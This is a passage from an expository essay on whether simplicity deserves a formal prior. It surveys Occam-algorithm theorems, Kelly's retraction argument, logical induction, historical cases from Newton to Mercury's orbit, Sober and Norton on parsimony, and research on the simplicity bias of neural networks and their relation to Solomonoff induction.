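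In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that the set of rules must be small and must also contain the true rule or a good approximation. Herrmann had argued that Occam algorithms need an unstated assumption to meet the second requirement, namely that the rules in each set are similar enough for one of them to come close to the truth. They reply that the definition already guarantees this, because the permitted length is never less than ℓ, so the true rule is always in the set. Someone who doesn't know ℓ can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits. An algorithm that considers only complex rules has no such procedure, and there may not even be a "most complex" rule to start from, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions.

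Keinath-Esmail and Louis have found a practical difference between the two algorithms, but they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules more likely to be true. In their view, length is a convenient scale with a natural zero, and any other discrete scale with a lowest value could replace it. They cite Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that no logical argument could connect simplicity with credibility. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* later added that Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined but dependent on how one describes the rules, as Occam algorithms are.

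So Occam algorithms need a list of rules to work through. As in Gilboa and Samuelson's model, other lists would also work, and the true rule's position on the list affects how much data the learner needs.

### Counting changes of mind

Kelly thinks arguments about prediction miss the point, because Occam's razor is supposed to help scientists find true theories. His own argument starts with a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. A scientist has to say what the total will be without knowing when the machine will stop.

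Suppose two particles have appeared. A scientist who follows the razor answers "two" and changes the answer only when another particle appears. If the total is n, this scientist retracts an answer at most n times. A bolder colleague answers "three" after the second particle. If no third particle appears, the colleague must eventually go back to "two", or would never reach the truth if the total is two. A third particle may then appear and force a return to "three". Since the second particle, the colleague has made two retractions and the first scientist one. Later particles can force both of them to retract once per particle, so the colleague's total stays higher.

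The result generalises to any problem in which any extra complexity will eventually show up, but may take arbitrarily long to do so. Kelly suggests small terms in an equation and weak causal links as examples. Among methods guaranteed to reach the truth eventually, those that accept only the simplest theory compatible with the evidence have the fewest retractions in the worst case. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* extends the theorem to methods that involve chance. The argument uses no prior and does not assume that the truth is simple. Kelly compares the razor to the advice of a resident who directs every lost driver to the same motorway entrance, which saves each driver a U-turn even though the resident doesn't know where any of them live.

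Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, applies the theorem to emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, with an unknown date for the change of colour. A scientist who answers "all green" until a blue one turns up retracts at most once. One who predicts a switch to blue in 2050 may have to retract if emeralds are still green after that date, and again if a blue one appears later. Renaming the colours does not change these counts, because Kelly defines a theory's complexity by its place in the structure of the problem.

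Which theory counts as simplest, however, depends on which possibilities the scientist admits. Suppose the possibilities were instead that emeralds follow the 2050 pattern for ever, or that they follow it up to some date and then reverse it. The 2050 pattern would then be the simplest theory, and "all green" would be one of the more complex ones, because it reverses the pattern in 2050. A scientist who answered "all green" would risk the extra retraction. Kelly's theorem takes the list of possibilities as given, so a preference for green can enter through the choice of that list.

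The theorem also doesn't favour doubling over the cake rule. If the counter never makes mistakes, the fifth number refutes one of them, so neither can fit the data indefinitely if the other is true, and they count as equally simple. Kelly's version of the razor allows an answer only if it is uniquely the simplest, so a scientist who follows it should wait for the fifth number and not guess 16. Waiting doesn't add a retraction, because moving from no answer to an answer doesn't count as one.

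Critics have also questioned what the theorem minimises. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a note by a statistician who is a friend of Kelly's, prefers this approach to nearly all others but finds its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" not compelling, though probably fixable. In the 2005 argument, a method may take any amount of time before answering, so having few retractions does not mean reaching the truth soon. A commenter on *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a forum post, objects that the rules of the game and the hostile behaviour of nature seem designed to favour the razor. The reply there is that Kelly wanted to find a sense in which the razor works without a prior that favours simplicity, and that worst-case efficiency is one.

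A more serious objection, from Fitzpatrick, is that the theorem does not justify the trust engineers place in aerodynamics when they put people in aircraft. The theorem supports holding the simplest theory now because doing so reduces retractions later, but the theory could still fail on the next flight. Kelly could answer that nobody can promise more without assuming something about the world. That may be correct, but then his theorem justifies a policy for revising theories and does not justify the scientist's confidence in today's theory.

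### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical induction* concerns a reasoner that has to judge mathematical statements, such as the claim that a certain huge number is prime, before it can prove or refute them. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner sets a price for each share every day. A trader is any efficient program that buys and sells at those prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if it makes unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

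The definition does not mention simplicity, but a weak form of the razor follows. Let κ(φ) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the statement φ on some fixed universal computer. For any logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that, if the axioms do not refute φ,

limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ)

To see why, suppose the bound failed for C = 1/100. Some statement that the axioms never refute would then have a price below 2^−κ(φ)/100. A trader who set aside 2^−κ(φ) for each statement could buy 100 shares in that statement. By the Kraft inequality, the amounts set aside add up to at most 1, so the trader would risk no more than 1 for shares that could be worth 100. If the bound failed for every C, similar traders could hold shares worth up to 1,000, 10,000 and so on. The paper proves that a logical inductor's prices cannot allow all of these trades.

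*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) connects the result with Solomonoff's work. The limiting prices dominate the universal prior M, meaning they never fall below a fixed fraction of its probabilities. They also give positive probability to some sequences that M rules out. A computer can calculate each day's prices but not M's forecasts, though the domination holds only for the limiting prices.

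Program lengths enter through the trader's budget, not the definition of a logical inductor, so the theorem derives a result about simplicity from an unrelated aim. That result is a lower bound on prices. A long statement can still have a price of 0.999 while a short one that the axioms leave undecided has a price of 0.01. The proof also requires only that the amounts set aside add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate them from below. As with Solomonoff's weights, the theorem still holds if the budgets of a short statement and a long one are swapped, though with a different constant. Since the theorem concerns the limit, it gives no lower bound on the price that a reasoner sets on any particular day.

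## How scientists judge simplicity without a formal measure

Every theorem so far requires someone to choose a language, a list of theories or a set of weights. Scientists have made such choices for centuries without a theorem, judging simplicity informally, one case at a time. This suggests a simple argument against the formal prior: human science has succeeded without one, so good science doesn't require one, and an AI can do without one too.

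This argument assumes that scientists had no formal prior, not even an unconscious one. It also assumes that their informal judgements helped and that what is enough for people is enough for a machine.

Scientists have mostly worked without a formal prior, though Harold Jeffreys did propose one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It gives a law written as a differential equation a prior of 2^−k, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Straight lines satisfy d²y/dx² = 0, so k is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Parabolas satisfy d³y/dx³ = 0, so k is 5 and they get half the weight. Karl Popper objected that a straight line also satisfies the second equation, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. Excluding straight lines from the parabolas removes the contradiction. Newton, Lavoisier and Darwin had no such rule.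 Many scientists now use criteria like Akaike's, but these compare models of one data set and don't put a prior on theories in general.

### Newton's rule, right and wrong

Newton's first rule was to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what we see. His second was to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton discusses one inference in which these rules led Newton to the truth and another in which they didn't.

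Newton's successful inference concerned the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. The Moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.00272 metres per second squared. If the force on it follows an inverse square law, it would accelerate 60², or 3,600, times as fast at the Earth's surface. That is about 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which stones fall. Newton concluded from his rules that one force, gravity, acts on both the Moon and the stones. If a separate force pulled on the Moon, he argued, both forces would act on a body near the ground, and it would fall twice as fast.

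Newton also gave the light of a kitchen fire and of the Sun as an example of effects with the same cause. He was wrong, because fires burn fuel and the Sun fuses atomic nuclei. In Norton's view, the success of each inference depended on whether its factual assumption was true. The Moon inference worked because lunar matter would behave like ordinary matter if someone brought it to the Earth. The fire inference failed because burning is not the only process likely to produce intense light.

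According to Steel's (2016) review of *Ockham's Razors*, Elliott Sober distinguishes a razor of silence from a bolder razor of denial. A scientist using the razor of silence takes no position on causes that the evidence does not require, while one using the razor of denial concludes that those causes do not exist. Lavoisier used the razor of denial when he wrote that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, its non-existence was "infinitely likely".

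Accepting A while staying silent about B does not require a simplicity prior, because under any prior "A is true" is at least as probable as "A and B are both true". Denying B requires further justification, because probability theory alone does not settle whether "A without B" is more probable than "A with B".

The study of where species live shows that denying something for the sake of simplicity can be a mistake. In 1761, the naturalist Buffon proposed that regions separated by natural barriers have different species, though some remote islands share species with distant continents. Darwin and Wallace explained both facts by migration and natural selection on continents that stayed in place. Rival theories added ancient land bridges and, in a version from the 1950s, moving continents. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a fairer test of Occam's razor than most, because on the evidence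 then available neither side was clearly better in other respects. Continents do move, so anyone who had denied it to keep the theory simple was wrong. The simpler theory was still partly right, since species do cross oceans and many of the proposed land bridges never existed.

### One value among five

Scientists also value qualities in a theory other than simplicity, and these can conflict with it. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1972), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn lists five standard criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Each is imprecise, and they often favour different theories.

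Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. Copernicus needed one circle per planet, and Ptolemy two, to explain the general pattern of planetary motion, including why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. But astronomers spent their time predicting where a planet would be on a given night, and this took about as much work in either system. Copernicus's system was therefore simpler for explaining the general pattern but not for making predictions. It was also no more accurate, and it contradicted the physics of the day, which explained why stones fall by assuming that the Earth was stationary at the centre of the universe.

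Copernicus correctly placed the Sun at the centre of the planetary system, but he used circles to describe the planets' orbits, which are ellipses. His system became more accurate than Ptolemy's only when Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made that improvement unless Kepler or someone else had already had other reasons to prefer a Sun-centred system. Science benefited because some astronomers gave simplicity more weight than others did. If thousands of copies of an AI shared one prior, they would lack this variety unless their designers added it.

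Kuhn denies that any rule fixes how much each criterion should count, and trusts the collective judgement of trained scientists instead. In his chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects to calling such criteria "values", because the word suggests that scientists may choose them freely, whereas when two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong.

Scientists disagree about Occam's razor. Riesch (2010) interviewed 40 scientists for *Simple or simplistic?* and found that they interpreted the razor in many ways. Many rejected it outright or accepted only a very limited version. By contrast, in a survey of 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics for a book on simplicity, almost all replied that simplicity played a role in their research. The biologist Francis Crick, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought the razor useful in physics but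 "very dangerous" in biology. Scientists may not work the way they say they do, but these answers make it hard to credit the success of science to one shared standard of simplicity.

### Sober: different reasons in different problems

In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober argues that parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible only if it is linked to a higher prior or a higher likelihood. Facts about the particular subject determine whether there is such a link.

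One of his examples concerns priors. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a circle with the adult males on the outside and the females and young inside. One explanation is that this behavior evolved by group selection, because herds that formed circles survived more often and founded more new herds, even though the males took risks for unrelated animals. In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed an explanation he considered more parsimonious. Each animal does what is best for itself, standing its ground against a predator that is small relative to it and running from one that is large. The adult males are large enough to stand their ground against wolves, while the smaller animals retreat to the middle.

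Both hypotheses predict the circle equally well, so Sober reads Williams's argument as a claim about priors. A trait that harms its owner can spread by group selection only if groups differ enough and found new groups before selfish animals take over within each one. Williams thought these conditions were rare. The low prior on group selection is therefore an estimate of how common populations that meet them are, and it stops mattering once a biologist finds that a species has such populations.

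In Sober's other example, parsimony affects the likelihood. Pigeons and sparrows have wings and iguanas do not, and biologists assume that the common ancestor of all three had none. If pigeons and sparrows are each other's closest relatives, wings need to have evolved only once. If sparrows are closer to iguanas, at least two changes are needed. Whether this favours the first family tree depends on how easily wings come and go. Each tree has four branches: one to the species outside the closest pair, one to the pair's shared ancestor, and one from there to each member of the pair. For different chances of gaining or losing wings along a branch, the probability of the observed pattern is:

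| Chance of a change along each branch | If pigeon and sparrow are closest | If sparrow and iguana are closest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every branch | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 on every branch | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 on the branches ending in pigeon and sparrow, 0.01 on the others | 0.093 | 0.088 |

The evidence favours the parsimonious tree by 9 to 1 in the first case and hardly at all in the other two. Sober also describes chances of change for which the evidence would favour the less parsimonious tree. Sober (2012) notes in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* that biologists often have data for which the most parsimonious tree is not the one with the highest likelihood.

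A general simplicity prior would not help with the birds. The two trees have the same shape, so their descriptions are about equally long, and the choice between them depends on how wings evolve. For the musk oxen, a general prior would replace an estimate that biologists can make directly. Sober adds that we cannot get a prior from ignorance alone, because an even split of probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A prior based on a count of parts or bits is a claim about the world, and anyone who uses it has to defend that claim.

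Steel admires Sober's analyses but thinks Sober dismisses Kevin Kelly's theory about changes of mind too quickly. Kelly objects that accounts like Sober's rely on assumptions about probability that are often hard to justify. For example, a biologist who does not know how easily wings evolve cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### Norton: simplicity as a stand-in for facts

Norton calls simplicity a surrogate for background facts. His example is a line of left and right footprints on a beach, which could have come from one bird or from two one-legged birds hopping one behind the other. One bird is the simpler hypothesis and almost certainly the right one. Further on, tracks cross the sand in every direction. One bird is again the simplest hypothesis, but most people would say that a flock had landed. They know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common, which explains both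 judgments, while a preference for fewer birds explains only the first.

Norton treats short descriptions in the same way. He thinks they are a good guide to truth if the language suits the subject, and that finding such a language takes most of the effort. In 1919 a newspaper reported that only twelve people in the world could understand Einstein's general theory of relativity. Physicists later changed the language they used to describe it, so by the 1970s a standard textbook was praising it as the simplest of all physical theories in its geometric foundation.

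Tide tables are a more practical example. Forecasters predict tides by adding up regular waves, using a method William Thomson introduced in 1867, and they take the periods of the waves from astronomy. The Moon's main contribution has a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the Sun's has a period of 12 hours. The highest tides come at new and full moon, when the two reinforce each other. The standard American method uses 37 waves, and a few difficult harbours need more than a hundred. Enough waves that each repeat a whole number of times in a fixed period would also reproduce any record of sea level. A forecaster could not work out which periods to use from a preference for few terms.

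If Norton is right, no single measure of simplicity will suit every science, and a prior based on description length will succeed only where someone has already built the relevant facts into the description language. An AI could still have formal priors for particular subjects, such as one for tides and another for family trees, and its designers could defend each with evidence.

Norton also accepts simplicity as a guide to what to test first. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. If this simple relation had been wrong, new data would have exposed the error sooner than if he had proposed a complicated curve, which could have been adjusted to fit the data.

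*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes between theories of induction are about their aims and standards, and that facts about a subject do not settle these disputes. For example, no fact about tides determines whether a scientist should minimise prediction errors, as Akaike's criterion is meant to do, or changes of mind, as Kelly recommends.

### Where complicated models do better

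Some recent successes came from models that are not simple by any ordinary measure. Dubova and colleagues cite networks that predict proteins' three-dimensional structures and climate forecasts that combine dozens of models. They consider several separate scientific aims and conclude that parsimony often helps scientists achieve them but is not a universal guide.

A simplifying assumption helps prediction if it is true. Assuming that an untested drug does nothing works well if most such drugs do nothing. Aspirin is known to affect the body, so a model that includes several side effects may predict better. There is little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend. But when brain activity is only drifting slowly, simple models of it can detect rhythms that do not exist.

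Simple models are often easier to understand, and short decision trees have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. But academic economists have misread even a one-variable regression. A readable model can also misdescribe the world. For example, the relation between the price of a Lego set and the minimum age printed on the box can come out positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

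Dubova and others simulated a community of scientists whose models of the world were all somewhat wrong. Some of the scientists chose experiments to distinguish between their models, or to confirm or refute them, while others chose at random. Random choice led to better models in every condition tested. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that the Bayesian advice to choose experiments on which rival hypotheses disagree works less well when all the hypotheses are wrong, as simplified models often are.

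When data are scarce, scientists often use simple models because they can't estimate more complicated ones. Dubova and colleagues point out that scientists can instead keep every model that has some support, as climate scientists do. With plenty of data, they can begin with a complex model and simplify it later. Psychologists, for example, fitted a large machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions, then used it to improve a simpler theory of moral judgement.

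These examples are evidence against a general preference for fewer parts, but weaker evidence against simplicity priors in general. A network with millions of weights may still favour smooth or regular patterns among those that fit its data, so its success does not show that a preference for simplicity is useless. Dubova and colleagues also note that parsimony guides research partly because it suits the limits of human thought, which may not constrain science done with AI. An AI might therefore need such heuristics less than people do, although people would still benefit from explanations they can follow.

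### Did scientists have a prior all along?

A defender of formal priors can reply that scientists had one without knowing it. Evolution and culture shaped their sense of what is simple, which may approximate a prior that nobody has written down. Some evidence supports this. Dubova and colleagues report that people without scientific training often prefer explanations that have fewer causes or could fit fewer possible outcomes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* describes a conjecture that a preference for simplicity may help the brain turn a film's still images into an experience of objects that persist and move. Some researchers model such processes with Bayesian methods.

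This is evidence that people favour simplicity in certain tasks, but not that one measure underlies all their judgements. The beach example seems to count against a single measure, since people prefer an explanation with one bird in the first case and many birds in the second. A Bayesian can answer that people started with one prior and then learned about birds. That is possible, but the answer has little content unless its defenders specify a measure and use it to predict judgements they had not already seen.

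Even if the reply is correct, it supports only part of the case for a formal prior. Scientists would have relied on a bias towards simplicity, but without writing it down or proving it right.

The reply is stronger when it concerns where background facts come from. Scientists learned about birds and tides by induction, which required earlier background facts, and so on back to a reasoner who knew very little. Norton argues in *What Powers Inductive Inference?* that the problem of continuing the series 1, 3, 5, 7 has no solution without background facts. By the same argument, someone who knows nothing about where 1, 2, 4, 8 came from has no grounds for predicting 16 or 15. That may be correct, but a child or the founder of a new science often has to guess anyway, and some inductive bias will determine the guess.

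Established sciences can also run out of background knowledge. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Adams each explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859, Le Verrier explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, Vulcan. The inference failed for Mercury because Newton's law of gravity, the background fact everyone relied on, was slightly wrong.

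A formal prior would probably not have done better. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Stating that change takes eight decimal places, or about 27 bits. Describing a new planet such as Vulcan takes six numbers for its orbit and one for its mass, or about 70 bits at three digits each. A prior based on description length would have favoured Hall's law over Vulcan, but astronomers eventually rejected both. The explanation was general relativity, which nobody comparing the two in the 1890s could have considered because it did not yet exist. In 1915 it predicted the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit as 43 seconds of arc per century, within the observed range of 40 to 50.

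The history of science is good evidence that people can do excellent science without a written and proven prior, but it is weaker evidence about machines. Scientists began with biases from evolution and culture, and they had centuries to correct one another. An AI has comparable biases only if its designers build them in or it learns them in training.

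## The preference for simplicity in trained neural networks

A neural network favours some functions before it has seen any data. The smallest example is a network with a single unit and two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset, and answers yes if the total is above zero and no otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 2^4, or 16, ways of answering them all. If someone draws the weights and the offset independently from a standard bell curve, some of these functions turn up far more often than others:

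| Function | Answers to 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0000 | 27.7% |
| Always yes | 1111 | 27.7% |
| Copy the first input | 0011 | 4.8% |
| Yes if either input is 1 | 0111 | 4.2% |
| Yes if both inputs are 1 | 0001 | 1.5% |
| Yes if exactly one input is 1 | 0110 | 0% |

An even split would give each function 6.25%. The two constant functions together get 55% because so many settings produce them. With an offset of 2, for example, any two weights between −1 and 1 give "always yes". To get "yes only if both inputs are 1", the offset must be negative enough to outweigh each weight alone but not the two together. Two weights of 1 and an offset of −1.5 work, but raising the first weight to 1.6 turns the function into "copy the first input".

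If a function constrains few of a network's parameters, a large share of the possible parameter settings will compute it. Similarly, Solomonoff's random programs are more likely to produce a behaviour that takes fewer bits to select. However, a function with a short description does not always get a large share of the settings. For example, no setting lets a single unit compute whether exactly one of its inputs is on.

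### Measuring a network's prior

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) repeated this exercise on a larger scale in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and took seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 input combinations and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew the parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each draw produced. A function's share of the draws estimates its prior probability in the strict Bayesian sense, at least for functions common enough to turn up.

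To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 answers in a fixed order and used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to earlier patterns. Any prior favours simplicity under some code, but this code did not come from the network, so a preference for simplicity under it was not guaranteed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

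The rate of that fall matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20. A learner can therefore favour each simple function over each complex one and still end up with a complex function nearly every time.

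Mingard and colleagues could test this because their units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Drawing the weights from a wider bell curve weakens such a network's bias toward simple functions. With the narrowest curve they compared, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a curve eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more probable than the simple ones.

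They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weaker bias. When the target was very complex, both did badly, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

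### Separating the prior from the data

A wider bell curve could change training in other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that the bias caused the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore used Bayes' theorem to predict which functions training would produce. For a network trained until it fits its training set exactly, the likelihood is 1 for every function that fits and 0 for every other. As in the proof about Occam algorithms, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples.

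This likelihood depends on the target and the number of examples but not on the network, which determines the prior independently of the data. The researchers grouped functions by complexity, estimated the likelihood for each group from its five most accurate members, and multiplied it by the prior from the random draws. They compared the result with networks trained from 1,000 random starting points by a version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. The prediction matched the main pattern across simple and complex targets, different amounts of data, and both strengths of bias. This is good evidence that the prior, rather than a side effect of the wider curve, explains most of the difference.

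The method does not scale to large networks, because nobody can list their functions or calculate the likelihoods. But Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. Weakening the bias increased the errors. The advantage of the stronger bias shrank when they gave a quarter or half of the digit training images wrong labels, which made the task more complex. They present the bias as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why one good network does better than another. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds.

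### A preference in place of a limit

The usual advice in statistics was to avoid overfitting by restricting a model to few parameters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends allowing every solution and attaching a preference to the simpler ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial, and no network is involved:

loss = misfit to the data + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

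Here w₁ is the coefficient of x, w₂ that of x², and so on, and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on x and 1,024 on x^10. The model therefore fits a straight line to points that lie on one, even if the formula has 150 terms available, but it can still use the higher terms when the data are more irregular. In Wilson's tests, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data and the complexity of the true curve.

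An experiment by Mingard and colleagues also supports the view that trained networks are biased toward simple functions. They discarded every function above a complexity limit, then gradually raised the limit. Once it passed the complexity of the target, an unbiased learner made steadily more errors, but the strongly biased network's errors hardly changed because it rarely learned the newly permitted functions.

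Wilson also gives a guarantee for individual hypotheses. If h has a description of K bits in a prefix-free code chosen before seeing the n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of h ≤ error on the sample + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network fits 50,000 pictures without error and compresses to 2,000 bits, its true error is at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. Wilson cites a real calculation of this kind that put the error of a network with millions of parameters below 16.6% on a standard set of photographs. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a low error bound if it compresses well. But like the theorem about Occam algorithms, this result works for any prior fixed in advance, so it gives no special role to short programs. The new observation is that trained networks do compress well.

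Wilson reports that larger networks often have a stronger bias towards simplicity and can take up less memory after training than smaller ones. His tentative explanation is that adding parameters increases the number of settings that give simple solutions faster than the number that overfit. In one experiment he cites, researchers tried random settings until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained in the usual way. This suggests the bias comes largely from the architecture and only partly from the training method. Researchers disagree about the effect of size. Mingard and colleagues found that it made little difference to the basic effect, and earlier work by Damien Teney and others found that a network's width changes what it can represent but not what it is biased towards.

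### Where another bias works better

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the usual bias toward simplicity does harm. They traced this bias mainly to the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For each task, the researchers had a program design an activation function by adjusting about 50 points on a curve. The program repeatedly trained a new network with the current curve, then changed the curve to reduce errors on examples held back from that training.

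For image classification, the program found a curve very close to one already in wide use, and it performed barely better than ReLU. Researchers had evidently found a nearly ideal bias for these tasks by trial and error. When the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, the new curves clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and the new curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets.

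The largest gains came in arithmetic. With a designed activation function that resembled a sine wave, networks learned about ten times faster to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27. Across 22 tasks of this type, a single shared activation function averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

These results show that the bias of ordinary networks is not the best for every task. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls as its input changes. A remainder that repeatedly climbs to 26 and drops back to 0 is complex by that measure, but a programmer can write it in a few characters. The arithmetic results are therefore evidence against favouring smooth functions, but much weaker evidence against favouring short descriptions.

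In another of their experiments, a network learned a simple rule rather than the one its designers may have wanted. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. The researchers then tested the network on images in which only one part was informative. An ordinary network scored no better than chance when that part was the photograph, because it had relied entirely on the digit. Changing the activation function could make the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training it drifted back to the digit.

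Both rules fitted every training example, as doubling and the cake rule both fit 1, 2, 4, 8. The network learned the easier rule because of its bias, and whether that was the right one depended on what the images were for. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have defeated engineers for decades, because such a solution probably depends on a superficial cue. It tests for this by training a deliberately small network on the same data. If the small network succeeds at a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut. The reason for this bias against simplicity is a fact about the problem, the kind of reason Sober asks for.

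### Simplicity as room for error

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes precise the idea that simple solutions occupy more of a network's parameter space. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ. For small ε, the volume of parameter space where the loss is within ε of the best possible is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a lower λ means that more settings are nearly as good as the best.

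With one parameter w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For an ε of 0.0001, the second range is ten times as wide as the first. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In networks it can be much lower, because the value of one parameter can make another irrelevant. Suppose a network outputs a × b × x and the right answer is always 0. If either a or b is 0, the other can take any value. Here λ is 1/2, although two parameters would normally give 1.

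The coefficient matters because of how Bayesian updating treats a region of settings. After n examples, settings whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the best have lost most of their weight. The remaining region has a volume of about n^−λ, so for a region whose best setting has average loss L,

−log(weight of the region) ≈ nL + λ log n

Suppose one solution has a λ of 10 and another has a λ of 50, but the simpler one has a loss 0.01 higher per example (using natural logarithms). At 1,000 examples, the simpler solution is 10 points worse on fit and 276 points better on complexity, so it is preferred. The more accurate solution is preferred only after about 43,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this as internal model selection. The penalty for complexity follows from the shape of the loss, so nobody has to add one. They caution that the theorems are about Bayesian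 updating and that ordinary training need not find the settings with the most Bayesian weight, though the theory has been a useful guide in experiments.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this coefficient with Solomonoff's prior, M. They construct a program that draws a model's parameters at random, to ever finer precision, and prints data from the model as it goes. The probability that this program prints a given data set is within a factor of about 5 of the probability that the Bayesian model assigns to it. M dominates this program's predictions, as it does those of every predictor in its pool. If the model meets Watanabe's conditions, it follows that

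−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + smaller terms

where L is now the average loss of the model's best setting. The cost of describing the model is a constant among the smaller terms.

The result puts a geometrical measure of simplicity and one based on programs in the same formula. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and some other program might describe the data in far fewer bits. The theorem does not show that M favours solutions with a low λ, or that a trained network behaves like M.

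### Do networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

Any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some computer, so a useful test has to specify the computer and measure the error. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. With unlimited programs, running time and data, a network that learned perfectly would reproduce a version of Solomonoff's predictor for that language.

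Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that had produced the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe that benchmark as loose, so a network can beat it without being close to the ideal. A stricter test used simpler random sources for which the best possible Bayesian predictor can be computed, and the largest transformer matched that predictor. However, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024. Training on random programs slightly improved transformers' accuracy on 15 other algorithmic tasks. The researchers suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction, but they did not test language models and do not guarantee that their own networks are universal.

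Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested the idea on real text. He passed random characters through networks with random weights, fed some of the output through further random networks, and trained a transformer on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The transformer had seen no human writing, but it predicted characters from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code much better than chance. It also beat a simple statistical model that counts which characters tend to follow which in the same passage, and larger transformers predicted better. When Bloem then trained one on Wikipedia or code, it reached about the same final performance as a network without this earlier training, but about a million examples sooner.

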